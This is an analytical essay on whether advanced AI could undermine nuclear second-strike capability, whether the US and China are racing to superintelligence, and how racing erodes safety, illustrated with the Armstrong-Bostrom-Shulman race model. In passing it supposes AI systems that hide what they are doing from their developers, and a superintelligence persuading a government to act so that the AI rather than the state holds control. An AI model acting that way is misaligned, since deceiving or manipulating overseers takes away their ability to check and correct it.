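Hacking is the most obvious way to avoid the delay, because an attacker can use the rival's own computers without building anything. The American lead in hacking is also clear. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the new Chinese model performed significantly worse than the latest frontier models. But a country can disconnect its computers, repair them and hit back. To turn a successful cyberattack into lasting control, the attacker would need to disarm its rival, nuclear weapons included, before the rival recovered.

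## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state that has fallen years behind in AI may still be able to destroy its rival's largest cities within half an hour. While it can do that, nobody can safely invade it or force it to surrender. The claim that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others therefore depends largely on whether AI could take this ability away.

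Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much it is worth in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely overthrow the regime and hasn't managed to stop its weapons programme. (The example isn't perfectly clean, because North Korea could also devastate Seoul with ordinary missiles.)

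Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Second-strike capability depends on weapons that are hard to find or destroy, and on communications that survive long enough to carry an order. The United States keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, on bombers and in hardened silos. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles on trucks. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways to defeat such a force: destroy the weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles.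 An attacker could combine all three, but would have to do so almost simultaneously.

### How well would an attack have to work?

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. It fires the remaining 100, and the attacker's defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent.

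| Warheads fired back | Each stopped with probability 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |

*Chance that at least one warhead gets through*

This calculation treats each interception as independent, but real failures tend to happen together. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. In the extreme case, where the defences either stop everything or stop nothing, an average success rate of 99 percent means a 1 percent chance that all 100 warheads land. A reckless leader might see those as better odds, though a failure would be far worse.

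Even a government ruthless enough to accept the loss of one city in exchange for ruling the world could hardly count on losing only one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that overlooked one submarine could lose most of its large cities.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining signals too faint for an analyst to notice, such as a slight sonar noise, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, or a wake on the surface. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines now in service.

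*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how an attacker might find and track submarines. A large constellation of radar satellites would look for wakes, other satellites would use lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. Pimpale thinks this has been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

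Specialists in submarine warfare are more sceptical. Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI for *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out a signal, would improve detection. The abstract on the Belfer Center's site calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick considers ocean geography as well as sensors, and points out that the same technology can help a navy protect its submarines. Winter-Levy reports Stefanick's conclusion that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

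Sanchez and Stefanick assess technologies that engineers can already describe, so their findings don't rule out an invention by a superintelligence. But the findings are a serious problem for Pimpale's plan, because cheaper satellites won't help if satellites can't reliably detect the submarines.

The defender could also respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that a state worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy can follow.

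From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough to make a disarming attack feasible. A navy can therefore become much better at finding submarines and still be far from finding all of them.

### Finding mobile launchers

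Mobile launchers look like a more promising target for AI. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries many pictures for training a recognition system. The AI would only need to narrow each launcher's location to a small area, which the attacker would then bombard with nuclear warheads. Since an attacker has a limited number of warheads, a smaller search area could make an otherwise hopeless attack possible.

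In 2021, *The Standstill Conundrum* warned that moving targets might become vulnerable. But the attacker has to find every launcher, deep inside enemy territory, and destroy them all within minutes or hours. The defender can hide launchers in tunnels, put nets over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster. It can also move launchers at night or under cloud, although radar satellites work in both conditions. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites.

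Most of these measures are cheap, and a country doesn't need advanced AI to put netting over a road. But it has to know that the measures are necessary, and a government that believed its launchers were still hidden might do nothing until it was too late.

### Stopping the missiles

A state with near-perfect missile defence would not need to find every enemy weapon. AI could predict a missile's path faster, distinguish warheads from decoys, and help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted "99%". That rate is impressive against conventional missiles, but in the example above, a nuclear attacker with the same rate would more likely than not lose at least one city.

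Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a defence has less than 30 minutes to detect and destroy them. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a proposed American system at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says even that system might stop only North Korea's missiles, not Russia's.

Pimpale argues that whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence depends on how much it costs to stop a missile compared with building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always overwhelm the defence for less money. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage.

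At these illustrative prices, interceptor costs would have to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut. That would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, before counting decoys, which are much cheaper than either. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration account for between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production, where Pimpale reasonably argues that components could be cheaper. For example, the devices satellites use to navigate can cost more than $100,000 each, although their parts may cost only a few thousand dollars.

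The defender could also avoid the interceptors by using hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight, or weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit and arrive from an unexpected direction. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach a port without passing through any missile defence. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Aschenbrenner might answer that superintelligence would detect the smugglers, but it would then need to stop nearly all smuggling as well as nearly all missiles.

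### Cutting the command links

A cyberattack could stop a launch order from reaching nuclear weapons without damaging the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy finds this threat the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Mythos showed, and the American nuclear command system alone includes more than 150 separate systems, some of which probably have undiscovered flaws.

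Nuclear weapons depend less on computers than most modern equipment does. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the first bombs had no computing equipment and that nuclear weapons aren't networked. States can keep critical systems off the internet, use codes printed on paper, and send the same order over several kinds of radio. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

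The attacker also can't test its software on the real system, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a war. It could build a model of the system, but only from what its spies had learned. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the system only temporarily. Fearon argues that the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. Hacking could give the attacker time to carry out the attacks already described, but it couldn't easily replace them.

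Retaliation may not require a working government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out its leadership. Goldstein and Salib expect that if states come to fear a sudden attack by AI, more of them will build such systems or let more officers order a launch. These changes would make deterrence harder to defeat but accidents much more likely.

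### New weapons

Aschenbrenner also imagines weapons that don't exist yet, such as millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could slip into the rival's territory, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. He even mentions deactivating all the bombs remotely, but doesn't explain how.

The drones are easier to discuss because known physical limits apply to them. A machine that small can't carry much fuel or explosive, so someone would have to release it near its target or give it a way to recharge. It might damage a truck or a submarine in port, but it couldn't follow a submarine across the Pacific. The attacker would also have to make and distribute enormous numbers of drones without anyone capturing one and taking it apart.

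Better versions of ordinary weapons may be a more immediate danger. An attacker already knows where fixed missile silos are, but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Greater accuracy would make this easier. Pimpale draws on work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press to argue that it would also allow smaller nuclear warheads, which might reduce the deaths from an attack from tens of millions to tens of thousands. A government might then feel less moral reluctance to strike first. Missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, leaving the defender little time to launch its own missiles before the attack arrived.

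### Could a superintelligence find another way?

Fearon thinks these countermeasures would hold even against a superintelligence, partly because greater intelligence doesn't make every problem solvable. If a commander secretly tosses a coin to choose between two routes, a superintelligence can't know the result without information about the toss. A disarming attack would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, against an opponent who was deliberately adding decoys and surprises. Simulations might help, but nobody could tell whether they were accurate until it was too late.

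He relies partly on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be beyond any possible computer. This argument may prove less than it appears to, because many problems that are impossible to solve exactly have good approximate solutions. But an approximate solution that misses one submarine would be a disaster, so Geist's point still has some force. Geist also expects AI to help the hider, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. AI could be a "fog of war machine", producing false signals faster than the other side could see through them.

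Rendall and colleagues reply that people are in no position to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They quote the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". People speculating about the question might be like gorillas who reasonably conclude that humans are too weak to defeat them, because they cannot imagine a rifle.

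The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, and he calls a disarming attack unlikely, not impossible. But the comparison doesn't show that deterrence would fail, because it would apply equally well to any other feat, including a perfect defence of submarines. Humans, unlike gorillas, also know a good deal of physics, and a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics too. Fearon worries that people can no longer discuss policy sensibly if they may imagine any power they like for AI.

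Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the AI's method was too advanced for any human to understand, the president's advisers couldn't check the claim, and they couldn't test it without starting a war. The government would have to risk its cities on a claim it couldn't verify. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to get the government to act anyway, but then it is doubtful that the state, rather than the AI, would be in control.

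Speed matters more than Fearon allows. Most of the countermeasures he describes would take months or years, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the answer. But the attacker would face delays too, and a rival would notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit. Hacking would avoid most of that delay and might come without warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons however the race turns out. That seems sensible for any nuclear state, because a government that waits for proof of a breakthrough may have no time to respond.

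In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that to dominate the world, a state would need to incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time. The United States would therefore have to disarm both Russia and China, and China would have to disarm both Russia and the United States.

### Dominating a state that keeps its weapons

A leader in AI could gain an advantage over a nuclear rival by becoming much richer, without touching the rival's arsenal. Fearon thinks this would make little difference to whether it could conquer a nuclear state, since enormous wealth hasn't allowed the United States to conquer North Korea. But a richer state can buy allies, control trade and pay for the expensive military projects that Pimpale describes. A rival with an economy one-tenth the size of the leader's might be safe from invasion but have very little say in how the world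 is run.

The leader in AI could also win wars in other countries. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. If the United States lost the AI race, its nuclear weapons would still protect its territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The loser would no longer have "the power to police the globe", a serious loss for a superpower but far short of subjugation.

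Subversion is a more troubling possibility, because nuclear weapons offer little protection against it. If an AI spent years persuading voters, bribing officials and helping friendly politicians win power, the target country would have no obvious moment to threaten nuclear war and might not know who was responsible. Fearon expects such propaganda to produce distrust and division rather than obedience, as social media already has. He considers it "fanciful" that an AI could bring most people round to its master's opinions. But division would still weaken the country, and a foreign power that only wanted to keep it from interfering might not care what its citizens believed.

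Finally, the leader might hope to get what it wanted just by threatening a disarming attack. Pimpale thinks a state with this ability could credibly threaten to win almost any war. But the target would have to believe the ability was real, and the obvious ways of proving it would help the target counter it. If the United States showed China the current positions of all its submarines, the Chinese navy would move them and start looking for the leak. If the United States offered no proof, China might assume it was bluffing. A Chinese government that feared for its survival could also respond with a nuclear threat, and the United States would have to decide how much it trusted its defences.

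## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

The United States and China could be racing to superintelligence even if AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, because governments can act on a mistaken belief that it can. In such a race, both states would aim to build superintelligence, know of each other's effort, and accept more risk to be first. They do know of each other's effort, since companies in both countries announce their models publicly. The other two conditions depend on the governments' motives, which may differ from those of their companies.

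### What the American government wants

American officials often talk about a race. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that one of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens by describing a race for "global dominance". In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues) and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

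Democrats have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, which said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China.

But none of these statements names superintelligence as the goal. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, which sounds more like a contest to get other countries using American chips and models. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though a government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably want to keep those chips at home.

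At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was boasting about existing products.

There is better evidence that the American government accepts more risk for the sake of its lead. In the same speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Rendall and colleagues note that his administration argues against regulation by citing the danger of losing ground to competitors. They also think it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.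 This fits much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's description of a racing state as one that avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals.

The US government has been much less consistent about slowing China. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips there, which angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200 under licence. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic is another sign of this.

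The American government clearly wants to stay ahead of China, and it is willing to give up some safety rules to do so. There is little evidence that it wants superintelligence in particular.

### What the American companies want

The leading American AI companies fit the definition better. Several say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and each knows the others are trying too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is among American companies.

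A race among companies can be as large as one among states. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

Even companies that want to slow down worry about China. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slower progress, but argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. Qian objects that no lead may ever feel big enough, because many Americans are still shaken by DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and suspect that China has a secret advantage that tests don't capture. If she is right, a company that sincerely wants to slow down might never do so.

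### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later plans have mostly treated AI as a means to economic growth. Williams (2025) describes Xi Jinping's slogan of "new productive forces", under which AI and related technologies are supposed to keep growth high, make China self-sufficient against American restrictions, and protect the Communist Party from economic shocks. The AI Plus plan of 2025 set targets for adopting AI but none for building AGI.

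Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and saw current methods as a promising step that probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. There was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project for AGI.

China is spending heavily on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an investment plan of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) from the state-owned Bank of China. But AI investment can fund factory robots as well as frontier models. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says that China leads in physical AI, meaning AI in machines such as robots, and that its policymakers have strong reasons to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. A country racing to superintelligence would want its own chips,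 but so would one that expected the United States to cut off its supply.

In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. An army can pursue that aim with systems much more limited than a superintelligence.

In public, Chinese officials reject the idea of a race. Xi said in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. BBC Mundo's *China rechaza la idea de que está en una “competencia maliciosa”* reports that, after Amodei's essay, Beijing denied being in a "malicious competition" with the United States over AI. These statements are weak evidence that China is not racing, because a country that is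 behind benefits when the leader shares.

On 26 September 2026, China's foreign ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation" in response to Trump's new name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ministry was being polite about vocabulary, and its statement doesn't mean that the Chinese government has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

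In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take its phrase *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

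The *Qiushi* article weakens the claim that Beijing regards superintelligence as science fiction. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to want to build superintelligence first, but also to fear that nobody could control it.

### What the Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies sound much more like their American competitors than like their own government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a stage on a path to superintelligence. Zhipu has said that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

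jacquesthibs nevertheless has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". In other words, they take AI that matches people seriously, but not yet AI that far exceeds them. Alibaba is an exception, at least in what it says. It also sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to predict ever more powerful AI.

Chinese companies could race without their government, but they would have trouble matching the American scale because they have far fewer chips. If the state wanted them to race, it could direct chips and money to one or two of them. It has shown no public sign of doing that.

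In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that neither country has the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to be first, "at any rate in public". The November statements don't overturn that judgement.

### Do American companies profit from talk of a race?

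Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 chapter. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In the 2026 paper "When the Chips Are Down", he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim then traced how the technology industry has used the story. A companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, sets out much of the evidence.

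Companies have used the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. In 2018 the Senate summoned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, over a scandal about his company's handling of personal data. He told senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". More recently, OpenAI warned that "America loses" if AI companies can't train on copyrighted material.

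Some companies have used the idea of a race with China to win government money. The data company Scale AI and the defence software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

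Investors have gained as well. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. It reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

This is good evidence that companies spread the story and profited from it, but it doesn't show that the story is false, since companies can also profit from true claims. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia makes money by selling them. Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, which suggests that selling AI is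 not his only aim.

The fear also came from outside the companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that talk of an AI cold war comes largely from state actors and policy commentators, who see AI as vital to national security. Transformer itself traces American fears to the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. Biden's officials seem to have believed what they said, since they privately told Axios that their AI decisions were meant to stop China from getting ahead.

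Transformer argues that a group of technology leaders, think tanks and foundations shaped those officials' views. The group included the research organisations RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder, so its criticism here includes its own backer.

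The lobbying evidence therefore explains much about why Americans believe in a race but shows very little about what China is doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China must rest on the Chinese evidence, which supports it fairly well, though less firmly after 2026 than before.

### Could China be hiding its aims?

One reply is that public statements reveal almost nothing about a secret policy. A plan from 2017 is especially poor evidence, because nearly everyone who follows AI has changed their views on AI since. If Beijing has decided to race, it probably decided recently and would have no reason to announce the decision.

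A race to superintelligence could be secret, but it would be hard to hide completely. The Soviet physicist Flerov suspected an American bomb project when relevant papers stopped appearing in journals, but Chinese AI developers are still publishing papers and the weights of leading models. The reported advice to Chinese AI researchers not to visit the United States looks more like the beginning of secrecy, although ordinary fear of industrial spying would also explain it.

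Another reply is that China may emphasise adoption because it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, and would race as soon as it could. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them leads the world. On that view, China can't accept second place for long.

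Some of Späth's own evidence weakens his argument. He describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. While that pattern lasts, being first is worth much less than his comparison with elections suggests. He says it may not last, because companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models.

Today's evidence can't refute the idea that China's aims will follow its abilities, because that idea predicts exactly the behaviour we see. The two replies also have different implications for American policy. If China is already racing in secret, chip controls slow it down. If it would race as soon as it had the chips, the controls delay the race. But if China would race mainly because it felt threatened, the controls could help to start a race.

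### How a false belief could start a race

Suppose neither government wants to race, but each is unsure whether the other is racing. A government loses L if it holds back while its rival races, and loses C if it takes on the needless risk of racing while its rival holds back. If it believes its rival is racing with probability p, racing looks better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L).

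If a government thinks that losing would be nine times as bad as racing needlessly, it will race once it puts the chance that its rival is racing above 10 percent. It doesn't have to believe in the race. It only has to be unable to rule it out, and the more it thinks is at stake, the less suspicion it needs. (This assumes that racing would actually prevent the loss, which is open to question.)

A security dilemma can turn suspicion of a race into a real one. If the United States restricts chip exports because it suspects a race, and China responds by investing heavily in its own chips, each side can take the other's move as proof that the other is racing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect" already under way. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the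 American story of a race takes hold.

By then, the people who first warned of a race would seem right, and it would be very hard to show that their warnings had helped cause it. The claim that the two countries are racing can therefore be false when people first make it and become true a few years later.

The process isn't automatic. China already wanted to be self-sufficient for economic reasons, so not every new chip factory is a reaction to the United States. Either government can make its intentions clearer, for example by continuing to publish research or letting outsiders inspect its largest data centres.

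### How to recognise a race

Zhang (2026) describes much of what people call the AI race as a contest over chips, supply chains and technical standards. For example, in April 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission tightened its restrictions on Chinese laboratories that test electronics, and Beijing protested sharply. Such a dispute could greatly affect trade without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

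Governments would behave differently if they were trying to reach superintelligence first:

| What to watch | In a race to superintelligence | In competition over markets | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Governments reserve them for the largest training runs at home | Governments help companies sell them abroad | The United States restricts sales to China but licenses some, and exports to the Gulf |
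| Model weights | Developers stop publishing them | Developers publish them to win users | Many Chinese developers still publish |
| The best models | Companies keep them for their own research | Companies sell them quickly | American companies sell most of them, often after months of internal use |
| Safety checks | Governments drop them when a rival advances | Governments tolerate some delay | Washington opposes binding international rules but has interrupted a release |
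| Official targets | A date for reaching superintelligence | Adoption, exports and standards | Both governments' main plans concern adoption or market leadership |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a government may hoard chips because it expects a war over Taiwan. The most convincing sign would be a government giving up something valuable to go faster. If Washington told its companies to stop selling their best models and use the chips for research, or if Beijing took chips away from its factories and gave them to a single laboratory, that government would be losing money and growth today, which it would be unlikely to accept unless it thought being first was worth more.

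## How a race lowers safety

A government that wants to get superintelligence first may have to give up some safety. Suppose the company in the opening case has a system that could build its own successor, and its engineers ask for three months to check whether the system hides what it is doing. The rival is a few months behind. The checks would use up much of the company's lead even if they found nothing wrong, and the system will probably be fine without them.

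Safety work takes time, and whoever builds advanced AI first gets most of the benefit, but a disaster would hurt everyone. A government that skips safety checks gets all of the extra chance of winning but shares the extra danger with its rival and with countries outside the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on companies, which risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

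Hurrying can be dangerous even when only those who hurry are harmed. The American armed forces moved quickly from biplanes to jets around the Second World War. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on risky technologies (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), cites a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during that period.

The atomic bomb is a more famous example, though a less clear one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them kept worrying until they tested the bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the decision to continue partly to fear of a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so a project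 that starts because of a race can evidently keep taking risks after the race is over.

### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model, which works like this:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
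- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory would be just as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − g. It has no reason to go much lower than that, so winning is worth just under s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe win. The laggard therefore holds back when

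s × (1 − e) ≥ s − g, or equivalently s ≤ g / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses the highest safety level that the laggard won't undercut. Since safety can't exceed 1, that level is the smaller of 1 and g / e.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to choose a safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by lowering its safety. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.32 it would get by losing. So the leader stays at 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster rises to 70 percent.

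| Gap | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

*The leader's safety level*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with less explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues also derive it, as a special case of a more general model, and calculate that the laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's, or 0.2 in the example. The laggard does harm by staying just close enough behind to stop the leader from being more careful. Its own recklessness never causes the disaster, because it loses the race.

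The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a "healthy lead" makes room for safety, but how much room also depends on enmity. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will have an enmity close to 1. If a government thinks its nuclear weapons would protect it even if it lost, its enmity will be lower, and the same lead will leave more room for safety. So the belief that AI will be decisive makes a race more dangerous even if the belief is wrong.

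The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how large a gap a seven-month lead in AI represents. A gap of 0.3 means the laggard would have to give up 30 percentage points of safety to draw level. The formula also gives a strange answer when two teams are level. The leader's safety is then zero for any enmity above zero, so even two teams that barely dislike each other would take no precautions. This happens because the model gives the whole prize to whichever team is ahead, however small its lead.

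### More rivals and more information

The full version of the model allows any number of teams, with random capabilities spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. The table uses the paper's formulas with a maximum of 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
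| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of a disaster*

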